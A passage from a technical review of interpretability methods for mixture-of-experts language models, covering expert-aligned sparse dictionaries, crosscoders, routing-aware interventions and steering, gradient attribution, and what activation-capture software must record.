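They compared this layout with three controls, each with the same limit of 32 active features. The last two columns give the explained variance after training on ten million tokens, averaged over three runs.

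| How the software picks a bank | Banks × features | Candidates per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By gate-weight rank, wide banks | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By gate-weight rank, narrow banks | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| By expert, reshuffled for each text sequence | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

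The rank-based controls use one bank for whichever expert has the highest gate weight, another for the second highest, and so on. With wide banks, the dictionary stores as many features as the expert-aligned one and can choose among sixteen times as many for each token. The expert-aligned dictionary still did better, so its lead does not come from storing more features. With narrow banks, the dictionary chooses among the same number of features per token as the expert-aligned one, so having fewer features to choose among cannot alone explain the lead.

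The reshuffled control keeps the architecture but breaks the lasting link between an expert and a bank. Its low reconstruction score is good evidence that this link matters. Its prediction score is harder to interpret. All eight open banks receive the same x, so a reshuffled bank's input does not indicate which expert's output it should predict, and almost any dictionary would do badly at that task.

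The differences are small but consistent. The narrowest margin was 0.038 in reconstruction (95% interval 0.035 to 0.040) and 0.060 in prediction (0.058 to 0.062). In both tasks, the worst expert-aligned run beat the best run of every control. Some of the advantage must come from the limited subspace that each expert can write to, since a bank that serves one expert has to cover only that subspace. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much.

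### How far the result goes

The experiment covers one layer of one model, and ten million tokens is only 611 training updates. The wide banks explained less variance in prediction than the narrow ones, although they store sixteen times as many features, which suggests they needed more training or different settings. But their deficit in reconstruction grew during the run, from about 0.028 after two million tokens to 0.037 after five million and 0.038 after ten million.

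The comparison was also not fully blind. Bistras and Johnson had used the evaluation text while developing the activation rule, and they knew the expert-aligned results before they trained the controls. They disclose both facts and say that both could favour their method. The method also took 10–16% longer to train than the wide banks, even though it had far fewer candidates to score.

A bigger gap is that the experiment doesn't include an ordinary SAE on the summed output. All four layouts work on separate expert outputs, so the results can't show that this placement is better than the usual one. The scores also measure the error on each expert separately, and an error that is small for one expert can be large compared with the sum. Suppose two experts output (3, 0) and (−3, 1), and the dictionary reproduces the first exactly but returns (−2.4, 0.8) for the second. If the average outputs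 are zero, the dictionary explains 98% of the variance in the separate outputs. But the true sum is (0, 1) and the reconstructed sum is (0.6, 0.8), so it explains only 60% of the variance in the update that the rest of the model receives.

Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the real output, or whether people can interpret the features. The reconstruction misses almost half of the variance (explained variance is 0.518), so the effect on prediction could be large.

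### The experts' own neurons as a dictionary

Each neuron already has a fixed output direction, so a simple baseline could replace the trained bank with the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output. Bistras and Johnson suggest this baseline but have not run it. It would need no training, but it has 704 candidates per expert instead of 512, and the software has to run the expert to find the top four.

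Results from dense models suggest that the baseline could be strong. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs.

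They also replaced feed-forward layers in Gemma 3 4B with only the most active neurons. This first gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. After they trained a linear correction, the FVU was still higher than with transcoders, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a layer more accurately but preserve the model's behaviour less well. The same could happen with expert-aligned dictionaries, so a comparison with native neurons should measure the change in the model's predictions as well as explained variance.

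Neurons did much worse than transcoders on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, then checked whether each feature's strongest activation fell on the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with a transcoder, 20.1% with the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and almost none with dense neurons. They attribute Gemma 4's advantage over dense neurons to the larger number of neurons in an MoE model. Each layer of Gemma 4 has 128 × 704 = 90,112 routed neurons, which also gave the search many more chances to find a match, but a neuron that responds to the right phrase is useful regardless of how many were searched.

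On this evidence, trained dictionaries seem most worthwhile on MoE models for fine-grained concepts, where even 90,000 neurons miss most of the targets.

### Dictionaries with experts of their own

Some SAEs have experts inside the dictionary, and their names make them easy to confuse with SAEs for MoE models. The Switch SAE divides its features among several small autoencoders and trains a new router to send each activation to one of them. This saves compute because each activation uses only one part of a very large dictionary. The language model can be dense, in which case the dictionary's routes don't correspond to anything in it.

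Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tested this design on GPT-2, a dense model. A Switch SAE with 24,576 features reconstructed activations no better than an ordinary TopK SAE with 768 features and similar compute. They found that the Switch SAE's experts stored many copies of the same features. Their version, Scale SAE, runs several experts at once and keeps the largest activations across all of them. With 32 to 128 active features, it had 37–43% less error than the best alternative.

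Training a router over Bistras and Johnson's 128 banks would show whether the language model's own routes are better than learned ones or just convenient. Their banks could also store duplicate features, as the Switch SAE does, but they have not checked.

In an expert-aligned dictionary, though, duplicates would be informative. Two banks with the same output direction would suggest that their experts write the same thing to the residual stream. If the matching features also responded to the same concept, this would show that several experts represent it together. If they responded to different concepts, the experts might be applying one operation to different inputs, a possibility Lasy and colleagues raise.

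### Comparing a model before and after tuning

For each token, a crosscoder computes one set of feature activations f_j from two models together, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder:

x̂_A = Σ f_j d_j^A and x̂_B = Σ f_j d_j^B

where d_j^A and d_j^B are the feature's directions in models A and B. If one of these vectors is much longer than the other, the feature mainly helps to reconstruct that model. The usual score compares their lengths:

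Δ_j = ½ [(‖d_j^A‖ − ‖d_j^B‖) / max(‖d_j^A‖, ‖d_j^B‖) + 1]

It is 1 for a feature that only A uses, 0 for one that only B uses, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, used crosscoders to compare MoE models before and after tuning them to follow user preferences. They counted a feature as belonging to the tuned model if it scored at least 0.9, meaning its vector for the original model is at most a fifth as long as its vector for the tuned model.

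| Model | Features | Variance explained | Features of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 65,536 | 0.80 | 111 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65,536 | 0.74 | 157 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 131,072 | 0.65 | 132 |

They attribute Mixtral's low figure to its larger activations, which also include more extreme values. The paper is unclear about where in the layer these crosscoders sit. Its equations define the activations as the residual stream with the experts' outputs added, but its appendix calls them "residual MLP contributions", which could mean the experts' outputs alone.

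The crosscoders had no information about routing, so Islam and colleagues linked features to experts afterwards. For each feature, they ranked experts by how much more often the router selected them on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens. The DeepSeek-R1 study lacked this baseline of other tokens. One Qwen feature responds to words about an audience's level of expertise, and 52% of the tokens that activate it go to expert 101 in layer 25, compared with about 6% for an average expert in that model.

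In Qwen, the links between features and experts had a stability of 0.81, measured as the agreement when Islam and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of the examples. With one expert per feature in a layer of 128, random choices would agree less than 1% of the time, so the links are real correlations. Distinctiveness, which is one minus the average overlap between different features' experts, was 0.94. Assigning experts at random would give 0.99, so the features share experts more often than chance would predict, although Islam and colleagues take the 0.94 as evidence that different features use different experts.

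The automatic descriptions of the features had average F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.70 on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, close to the 0.67 that always answering "active" would score. For the strongest activations the scores were 0.81 to 0.88, so the descriptions are probably reliable only for those.

### Comparing a dense model with an MoE model

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied the method to two separately trained models. Each had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and both were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. The crosscoder took the output of each model's third layer as input and explained about 87% of the variance.

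| Group | Score Δ, with the dense model as A | Features |
|---|---|---|
| MoE only | 0–0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense only | 0.7–1 | 3,226 |

They conclude that the MoE model learns fewer features of its own and that these are more specialised. However, the MoE-only features were active on more tokens than the shared ones, and the dense-only features on fewer. Features that are active more often are, if anything, less specialised. They did not examine what the features respond to.

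The term "dense-only" also overstates the difference. A score above 0.7 means that a feature's MoE vector is less than 60% as long as its dense one, so a dense-only feature can still contribute a good deal to both reconstructions. The lengths also depend on the scale of each model's activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as large as the MoE model's but the models were otherwise identical, every feature would count as dense-only. The paper does not mention putting the activations on a common scale.

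The count of shared features is the most doubtful of the three, because the score ignores direction. A feature with the vector (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) or (−1, 0) in the other gets exactly 0.5. Chaudhari and colleagues found that many "shared" features in an ordinary crosscoder had directions with a cosine similarity near zero. They therefore forced a chosen subset to use the same direction in both models. Those features have a cosine similarity of about 1 by design, but the others in the shared range still did not line up, and some pointed in opposite directions. The paper does not give the size of the subset, so we can't tell how many of the 18,940 are shared only because the method required it.

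Two models can share a feature even if its directions in them are unrelated, though. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the original's directions, so comparing them makes sense, but two models trained from scratch have no common coordinate system. Rotating one model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match would change the direction of every feature while leaving the model's behaviour essentially the same. So the directions for a concept that both models represent could easily have a cosine similarity near zero. A similarity near −1 is harder to explain, since two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never opposite.

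A better test would compare feature activations instead of directions. Researchers could run the crosscoder's encoder on the dense model's activations alone, then on the MoE model's alone, and check which tokens activate each feature. If a feature is active on the same tokens both times, both models represent whatever it responds to. If it is active only with the dense model's input, the crosscoder has attached an MoE direction to a dense feature, and the feature should not count as shared.

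## Interventions that can change the route

To learn whether a model uses a direction found with a probe or dictionary, a researcher has to edit the activations and see what changes. In an MoE model, an edit to the residual stream changes what the selected experts compute, because they receive a different input, and it may also change which experts the router selects.

### Frozen and re-routed effects

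Let x be the original activation and x′ the edited one. Let ρ and ρ′ be the routes, including gate weights, that the router chooses for each, and let F be the output of interest. Then

total effect = F(x′, ρ′) − F(x, ρ)

frozen-route effect = F(x′, ρ) − F(x, ρ)

difference = F(x′, ρ′) − F(x′, ρ)

The difference is the effect of switching routes on the edited activation.

In this example, a layer selects one expert with a gate weight of 1. The residual stream x has two dimensions, and its coordinates are the router scores for experts 1 and 2. The experts are E1(x) = (0, x₂) and E2(x) = (3, 0), and the layer's output is x + E(x), where E is the expert used. For x = (1.0, 0.9), the router selects expert 1. Adding (0, 0.2) changes x to (1.0, 1.1), so the router selects expert 2 instead. The table shows the output for each combination of input and expert.

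| Input | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 1.8) | (4.0, 0.9) |
| Edited, (1.0, 1.1) | (1.0, 2.2) | (4.0, 1.1) |

With the route frozen, the edit changes the output by (0, 0.4). When the router recomputes the route, the change is (3.0, −0.7), so even the sign of the change in the second coordinate differs.

The difference between them is (3.0, −1.1). Switching experts on the original input would have changed the output by (3.0, −0.9) instead. Expert 1 uses the second coordinate and expert 2 ignores it, so the effect of the route depends on the input.

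*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) fills in the same four cells for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. It pairs original and quantised computation with each of the original and quantised routes. The paper calls its measure of the route's share a controlled contribution rather than a natural indirect effect, because the frozen run combines a route with a hidden state that did not produce it. The distinction comes from mediation analysis, which splits an effect by pathway. *A Tutorial on Conducting Mediation Analysis with Exposure Mixtures* (2025) defines a controlled effect as one in which the researcher sets the intermediate variable to a chosen value.

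The re-routed version shows what the model will do if someone makes the edit, which is what a developer who plans to steer a deployed model needs to know. The frozen version shows what the edit does through the experts the model was already using. A researcher who claims that certain experts read a concept from the stream needs the frozen version, because a large total effect could come entirely from a switch to other experts.

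### Why later layers matter

An edited layer's output reaches the router in every later layer, and attention carries the change to later tokens. The researcher therefore has to decide what happens in those layers too.

Suppose a second layer with the same router and experts follows the one in the example. In the original run, it receives (1.0, 1.8), selects expert 2 and outputs (4.0, 1.8). The table shows the final change for three ways of handling the edit.

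| First layer | Second layer | Change in final output |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | (0, 0.4) |
| Free | Free | (0, 0.4) |
| Free | Frozen | (3.0, −0.7) |

When both layers are free to re-route, the second layer also switches experts, and the effects of the two switches happen to cancel. Freezing only the second layer's routing would produce a large effect that appears in neither the fully frozen nor the fully re-routed run.

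Such knock-on changes are common in real models. When Xu and colleagues replaced experts in two or three layers, the selected experts also changed in an average of 3.2 other layers in Qwen3.6 and 2.3 in Gemma 4.

Studies also define a fixed route differently. The quantisation study keeps both the original experts and their gate weights, while Xu and colleagues keep the experts but let the gate weights change in response to the edit. An edit that doubles a selected expert's gate weight doubles the scale of that expert's write to the residual stream. Fixed-route results include this change under Xu and colleagues' definition but not under the quantisation study's.

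Freezing the routes is harder when the model generates text. Once the edited model produces a different token, the original run has no matching route for that position. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring probabilities on a fixed text, or by running the unedited model on the edited model's text and using the routes from that run.

### Patching and factual recall

Suppose a researcher copies the complete stream vector just before a routed layer from one run into another. The router then receives the donor's input at that position and selects the donor's experts, so the layer computes exactly what it did in the donor run. Re-routing is more natural here than freezing the recipient's route, which would send the vector to experts that the router never selected for it.

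Patching a single direction is different because it creates a vector that occurred in neither run, so it makes sense to report both versions. Patching the layer's output bypasses that layer's router, but it can still change the routing in later layers.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) patched both whole layers and single experts. Their prompts state a subject and a relation, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They scored the model's output by subtracting the logit of a false answer (Milan) from the logit of the true one (Virginia). They lowered this score by adding noise to the subject's token embeddings, then measured how much of the drop each patch reversed.

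The experiment used 256 facts per model, half to choose a layer and an expert and half to test the choice. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the clean MoE output of layer 44 at the last token raised the score by 0.90 on the test facts.

To patch a single expert e, they first measured its contribution in each run as the layer's output minus the output without that expert:

c_e = MoE(x) − MoE(x without e)

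They did not substitute another expert or rescale the other gate weights. They then subtracted the noised run's c_e from the clean run's c_e and added the difference to the noised layer's output.

Patching expert 69 raised the score by 0.46, about half the effect of patching the whole layer and 0.40 more than patching other experts that were active on the same fact. Some of this lead came from the size of the expert's write, since scaling all patches to equal length cut the lead to 0.19. Patches taken from the wrong fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the expert's contribution depends on the fact.

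The expert is still only part of the mechanism. The patch made the true answer more probable in 67% of cases but never made it the model's top prediction. On facts where the researchers could rank the expert, it ranked 2.9 on average among the active experts.

In Mixtral, the same procedure picked expert 6 in layer 19, but that expert did 0.18 worse than other active experts. However, the pair of experts the router selected in the clean run restored 0.30 more than randomly sampled pairs. So a layer can matter for a fact even when no single expert stands out.

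Lu and colleagues describe these as fixed-routing effects, but each run keeps its own route. If the noised run does not select expert 69, the expert contributes nothing there, and the patch adds its entire clean write. Suppose that write is worth 2 points, and that the expert would have written 1.9 points' worth on the noised input with its clean gate weight. Then 1.9 points of the patch's effect would come from selecting the expert, and only 0.1 from the change in what it computes. Running the clean run's experts on the noised input would separate these two effects.

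The search also excluded experts that handle only a few facts, because a candidate had to be active on at least 64 of the 128 facts used for selection. Expert 69 may therefore do something that many facts need, such as promoting an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. Finding experts for particular facts requires another approach. Models can often recall a fact in one language but not in another, and *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses this by contrasting the routes between languages.

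### Three ways to remove an expert

Ablation removes a component to see how much the model depends on it. In a dense model, researchers usually set the component's output to zero or to its average. When they remove an expert from an MoE layer, they must also decide what to do with its place among the active experts.

Suppose a layer selects two of three experts, A, B and C, whose outputs are 5, 1 and 4. It normally selects A and B with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so its output is 3.4. If A is unavailable, it selects B and C with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

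| How the researcher removes A | New output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A's write and leave the rest alone | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Delete it and rescale B's weight to 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Block A and let the router select C | 2.2 | 1.2 |

All three methods are valid, but they can give different estimates of the same expert's importance. Deleting the write measures what A contributed in the original run. Blocking A measures how well the layer performs without it, so A looks dispensable if another expert replaces it well.

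*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* uses both approaches on a purpose-built model with about 80 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert is a single neuron, with one input direction and one output direction. The router compares a 64-dimensional summary of each token with a learned point for each expert, called its centroid, and selects the nearest.

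After the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model gave "brain" a probability of 15.6%. Setting one expert's weights to zero lowered this to 3.9%. The router could still select that expert, but the expert then contributed nothing.

In another test, the researchers stopped the router from selecting certain experts. Blocking an expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking one associated with geography lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and discourse words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on those prompts.

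Blocking one random expert, the paper's control, had no effect. This is a weak control because each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so blocking a random one would almost never change anything. Lu and colleagues used active experts for comparison, which is a much better control.

Stronger evidence comes from rewriting the geographic expert's output direction, which changes the expert's output without blocking its selection. This lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on the control prompts.

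How often the router selects an expert does not show what would happen without it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese criticise pruning research for assuming, and rarely testing, that usage rates and gate weights predict the effect of removal. Studies can also use the same name for different measurements. *What Gets Activated* (2026) calculates an expert's "causal effect" by changing router scores by one unit, so its results are not comparable with those from deleting an expert.

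### Steering vectors and the route

A steering vector that works at low strength can have a quite different effect at high strength, because it may push some tokens across a routing boundary. In the example, adding (0, 0.05) raises the second coordinate of the output by 0.1, but adding (0, 0.2) lowers it by 0.7. Plotting the effect against the vector's strength would show this reversal, although averaging over many tokens could hide it if the tokens switch experts at different strengths.

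Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, found that steering methods developed for dense models disturb the router scores and send tokens to other experts. On Mixtral, keeping the original routing decisions made four such methods work much better. This comparison isolates the effect of routing fairly well, because the steering methods stay the same.

One version of steering is designed to leave routing largely undisturbed. On average over six models, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully, from 41.0% to 58.6%. The success rate for editing facts in the CounterFact dataset rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from preserving the route and how much from the choice of steering vector.

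Edits to a model's weights can disturb routing even more widely. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) compared the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B selected before and after 1,000 factual edits. With ordinary fine-tuning, the Jaccard overlap was 24–30%, meaning that about three or four of the eight selected experts stayed the same. The overlap was nearly as low, 25–31%, for facts the edits were not meant to change. The method proposed in *MoEEdit* (2026) to limit this drift kept the overlap at 87–90%, or about seven and a half experts.

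A count of changed experts needs a baseline, because almost any large enough edit will change some routes. For steering, a good control is a random vector with the same norm. If the steering vector changes no more routes than the random one, the re-routing is probably a side effect of the vector's norm. The frozen-route result would then show the vector's effect without re-routing.

### Steering through the router alone

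Researchers can also change the route without editing the stream. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B in *What MoE Routing Controls*. They took a few tokens with a shared function or topic, found the most common top expert in each layer, and added a fixed amount to that expert's router score during generation. The router still chose the other seven experts.

Changing the route can have a large effect on the output. In one test, researchers took the path that colons follow in clock times and applied it to colons in Python code that would normally introduce a type, such as "int" or "float". The share of digits in the generated text rose from 9% to 79%. With a path of random experts, the share was 2%.

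Topics were harder to control. A path built from Chinese words about religion raised the probability of English religious words from about 0.1% to 0.8%. Since the two languages share no tokens here, this is good evidence that the experts respond to the topic. But these increases had little effect on what the model wrote. Money words were 3.6 times as probable with a money path as with a random path, yet only about 1% of the generated words were about money, no more than with the random path.

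Of nine topics, religion and money could be steered strongly and law weakly, but the other six did not respond reliably. Promoting the path for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. Tokens with related meanings may share a path, as Ye and colleagues found, but forcing other tokens onto that path doesn't necessarily produce that meaning.

Digits may respond so well to steering because each digit in the text makes another more likely. Steering only the first four generated tokens still gave 60% digits. Part of the effect on a long passage therefore comes from the text already written, not from the experts that process the current token.

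Athmaram and colleagues argue that they can attribute changes in the output to the choice of experts, because each expert receives the same input as before. The input is unchanged only in the first steered layer. In later layers, experts receive a residual stream that earlier switches have altered.

Their method also changes gate weights. The added score raised the top expert's weight from its usual 0.42 or so to 0.96, leaving almost no weight for the other seven. The researchers therefore forced experts for religion into the selected set at several lower weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, religious words were 3.5 times as likely as without steering. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, there was no effect. Random experts didn't make religious words more likely at any weight. The choice of expert therefore matters, but selecting the right one is not enough if its gate weight is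 small.

The results fit those of Zhang and colleagues. A steering vector that accidentally changes the route may act like a random path, disrupting the output without moving it towards the goal. A deliberately chosen path can help. Changing a few experts can also alter when a model refuses, so routing matters for safety as well as style and topic.

In the purpose-built model, steering towards the centroid of an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. A small absolute increase can produce a large percentage when the starting probability is tiny, as it presumably was on prompts such as "The recipe calls for". But the increase was also large on prompts that already suited time words, where the probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49.

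Steering towards two experts at once worked much better when they were in different layers. Steering towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%. Adding a number expert from another layer lowered the increase to 513%, but adding a geographic expert from the same layer lowered it to 41%. Each adjustment moves the token in the router's space, which changes its similarity to every expert in that layer.

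The same model with an ordinary linear router also responded to steering, with increases of up to 293%, so the effect doesn't depend on centroids. It is less clear whether the effect would be as strong in a large model, because each expert there contains hundreds or thousands of neurons.

### What gradients miss

Running a model for every possible edit is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at the original activation by the proposed change. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that this is the same as integrated gradients with one step. The full version averages the gradient over many points between a baseline and the actual input.

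Gradients do pass through the gate weights. When a softmax covers only the selected experts, *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the derivative of the layer's output y with respect to expert j's score s_j as

∂y/∂s_j = g_j (E_j(x) − y) if the layer selects j, and 0 otherwise

Raising a selected expert's score moves the output towards what that expert computes. The output's derivative with respect to an unselected expert's score is zero, even if that expert narrowly missed selection and would have written something completely different. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to training routers, since the choice of experts provides no gradient.

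OLMoE's softmax covers all the experts, so an unselected expert's score has a gradient. It equals −p_j y, where p_j is that expert's probability and y is the layer's output. The gradient doesn't depend on the expert's own output, E_j(x), so it gives no information about what the model would compute if the router switched to that expert.

In the one-layer example, attribution patching predicts a change of (0, 0.4), which equals the frozen-route effect but not the re-routed effect of (3.0, −0.7). The second coordinate of the output rises at a rate of 2 before the switch and 1 after it, so averaging gradients along the path from the original input to the edited one gives (0, 0.3), which matches neither effect.

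*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this error in OLMoE. Integrated gradients scores should add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the actual text. Nguyen calculated the gap between the scores' sum and that change, as a percentage of the change, for 60 questions. When the router chose experts again at each step, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the experts fixed to those selected for the actual text, it fell steadily from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

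The baseline in this test is a set of all-zero embeddings. The frozen model processes them with the experts chosen for the real text, so the method explains a different change from the one the ordinary model makes when it re-routes. The smaller gap means that the method is more accurate for the frozen model, but not that its scores better explain the ordinary one.

The scores can still be useful when the gap is large. Nguyen removed tokens from the text in order of their scores and let the router reselect experts. For 91% of predictions, this order was better than a random one at finding the tokens that mattered. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking performed.

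Missed switches can still lead researchers to study the wrong components. Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of expert replacements. The table gives the average share of the true top five that each method found.

| Method | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 54% | 63% |
| First and second derivatives at five points | 63% | 78% |
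| Sum of the measured single-replacement effects | 69% | 77% |
| Xu and colleagues' correction for later switches | 79% | 83% |

Random picks would find about 16% of the strongest combinations, so even attribution patching is informative. The sum of single effects comes from real runs, in which later layers could re-route tokens, but it still misses many of these combinations. Two edits that don't change any routes on their own may together push a token over a routing boundary.

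Gradients are more reliable for questions about experts that are already active. *Beyond Routing* (2026) examined a model that selects eight experts and measured how much the prediction would improve if one of the eight supplied the layer's whole output. Ranking the experts by gradient correlated with the ranking by measured improvement at 0.60, while ranking them by router score correlated at 0.03. The gradient identified the best expert about half the time, compared with one time in eight for the router score.

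Researchers can reasonably use gradients to shortlist edits and then run the model with each edit on the list. An edit that changes which experts are selected can still get a low gradient score, so researchers should also test some low-scoring edits on tokens where the lowest-scoring selected expert barely outscored the next one.

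## What the software must record and reproduce

Researchers can freeze a route during an intervention only if the software has recorded it. Probes, dictionaries and attribution need other values from the same forward pass, and some of those exist only briefly while the model runs. A second run of the same text may use different experts, so it may not recover a missing value.

### One token through a routed layer

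For one token in one MoE layer, a complete record contains the following values, in roughly the order the model computes them:

1. The residual stream just before the layer, after attention has added its update.
2. The router's exact input, normally the normalised stream.
3. The router scores for all the experts, before any selection bias.
4. The scores after the bias, which decide the selection.
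5. The ID numbers of the selected experts.
6. Their gate weights, after any normalisation and scaling.
7. Each selected expert's output, before the gate weight multiplies it.
8. The output of any shared expert.
9. The sum of the weighted outputs, before and after any final normalisation.
10. The residual stream after the layer.

Scores from one stage can't replace scores from another. For example, vLLM, an inference engine (software that runs trained models efficiently), includes code for a model called Inkling, which adds a bias to sigmoid scores to select experts. Inkling then computes gate weights over the selected and shared experts together and multiplies them by two scale factors. Anyone who saved only the raw scores would need the bias, the normalisation rule and both factors to recover the gate weights.

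Variable names can also mislead. In one function of vLLM's backend for Hugging Face models, the argument called "gating_output" holds finished gate weights, not router scores.

Bistras and Johnson needed most of these values for their expert-aligned dictionaries. They also published the exact model and dataset revisions, which are necessary to repeat the capture reliably.

### Why some values are hard to capture

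Interpretability libraries usually read activations with hooks, which are functions that run whenever the part of the model they are attached to runs. Hooks work well for the residual stream because each layer has a clear input and output. Hooks are harder to use on individual experts. In the Qwen3 code that TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_moe module* describes, a layer keeps the weights of all 128 experts together in three-dimensional arrays, so no individual expert has a separate component to attach a hook to.

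Fused kernels cause a similar problem. A fused kernel is a GPU program that carries out several steps without returning the intermediate results. The fused MoE function in VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* takes the token vectors, gate weights, expert IDs and all the experts' matrices in a single call. A hook around such a call can normally read the inputs and the summed output, but not the separate expert outputs.

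vLLM's documentation for version 0.21.0, *Routed Experts Replay*, describes two ways to capture expert IDs. For models in bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, expert selection is a separate step, and the software copies the IDs afterwards. For some 8-bit models, one kernel both selects the experts and does their computation, so the kernel itself has to write out the IDs.

Engines also save time with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it. Ordinary Python hooks don't run during the replay, so the earlier version of vLLM's route capture could return stale data with no obvious sign of an error. The interpretability company Goodfire used a simpler solution, described in its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, and ran the MoE model Kimi K2 Thinking without CUDA graphs. It only needed activations from existing text, and the graphs mainly help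 when a model generates new text.

The amount of data also varies between experts. If 1,000 tokens each go to 8 of 128 experts, an expert receives 62.5 tokens on average, but one may receive 300 and another none. Padding every expert's list to 300 entries would take 38,400 rows for 8,000 real outputs. Organising the data by token is usually easier, since every token has eight outputs and eight expert IDs. Researchers can then sort the rows by ID to study one expert.

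Large models run on several devices. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix between them, so each device computes only part of an expert's output. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different devices and sends each token to the devices that hold its experts, as vLLM explains in a post on serving DeepSeek models. A token's eight outputs may therefore come from several devices, and the software has to match them by request, position, layer and expert.

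The residual stream is easier to capture. Under tensor parallelism, the devices combine their partial results at the end of each layer, so every device then has the same complete stream. Goodfire captured it at that point.

The software must also match expert IDs to the right tokens. As of 21 September 2026, vLLM's capture code handles four arrangements of the IDs, depending on how the engine divides the tokens. In one, a device receives the IDs for every device's tokens, and in another it receives them for only some of its own tokens. Software that assumed the wrong arrangement could attach one request's route to another request's tokens.

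### What to store and what to recompute

The table gives the storage for all 48 MoE layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, assuming two bytes per number. The model has a width of 2,048 and selects 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer.

| Quantity | Numbers per token | Bytes per token | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected expert IDs | 384 | 768 | 0.8 GB |
| Gate weights | 384 | 768 | 0.8 GB |
| All router scores | 6,144 | 12,288 | 12 GB |
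| One residual vector per layer | 98,304 | 196,608 | 197 GB |
| Neurons of the selected experts | 294,912 | 589,824 | 590 GB |
| Outputs of the selected experts | 786,432 | 1,572,864 | 1,573 GB |

The separate expert outputs take eight times as much space as the residual stream. Saving the neuron activations and multiplying them by the expert's output matrix later takes less space, because an expert in this model has 768 neurons and outputs 2,048 numbers. This saves no space in gpt-oss-20b, whose experts have as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

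A layer's input and weights are enough to recompute each expert's write, so it usually makes more sense to store inputs than outputs. The stream just before an MoE layer is the most useful vector to keep. Normalising it gives the input to the router and experts, and adding the layer's update gives the stream after the layer.

A good default is therefore to store that stream with the expert IDs, gate weights and router scores. This takes 210,432 bytes per token, only 7% more than the stream alone. For a single layer it takes 4,384 bytes per token, or about 4.4 GB for a million tokens. Researchers can then recompute expert outputs for the tokens they want to study, using the saved IDs because running the selection again may select different experts.

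Goodfire saved the residual stream only at the end of each layer, which is enough for many probes. But the saved vectors don't include the router's input, because attention updates the stream before the router runs. Recovering that input requires rerunning the layer's attention on the saved vectors from the current and all earlier positions.

The smallest useful record contains only the text and the expert IDs. A researcher can rerun the model on that text with those experts to capture anything else, although the activations will only approximately match the originals.

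### Why the same text can take another route

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router keeps the eight highest scores, so a small error can change the route when the eighth and ninth are nearly equal. For example, bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so scores of 2.013 and 2.009 both round to 2.015625. Which expert runs then depends on how the software breaks ties. Readers can't tell from scores saved in this format which expert was ahead, which is another reason to save the expert IDs. Saving the scores at four bytes each instead of two adds 12,288 bytes per token.

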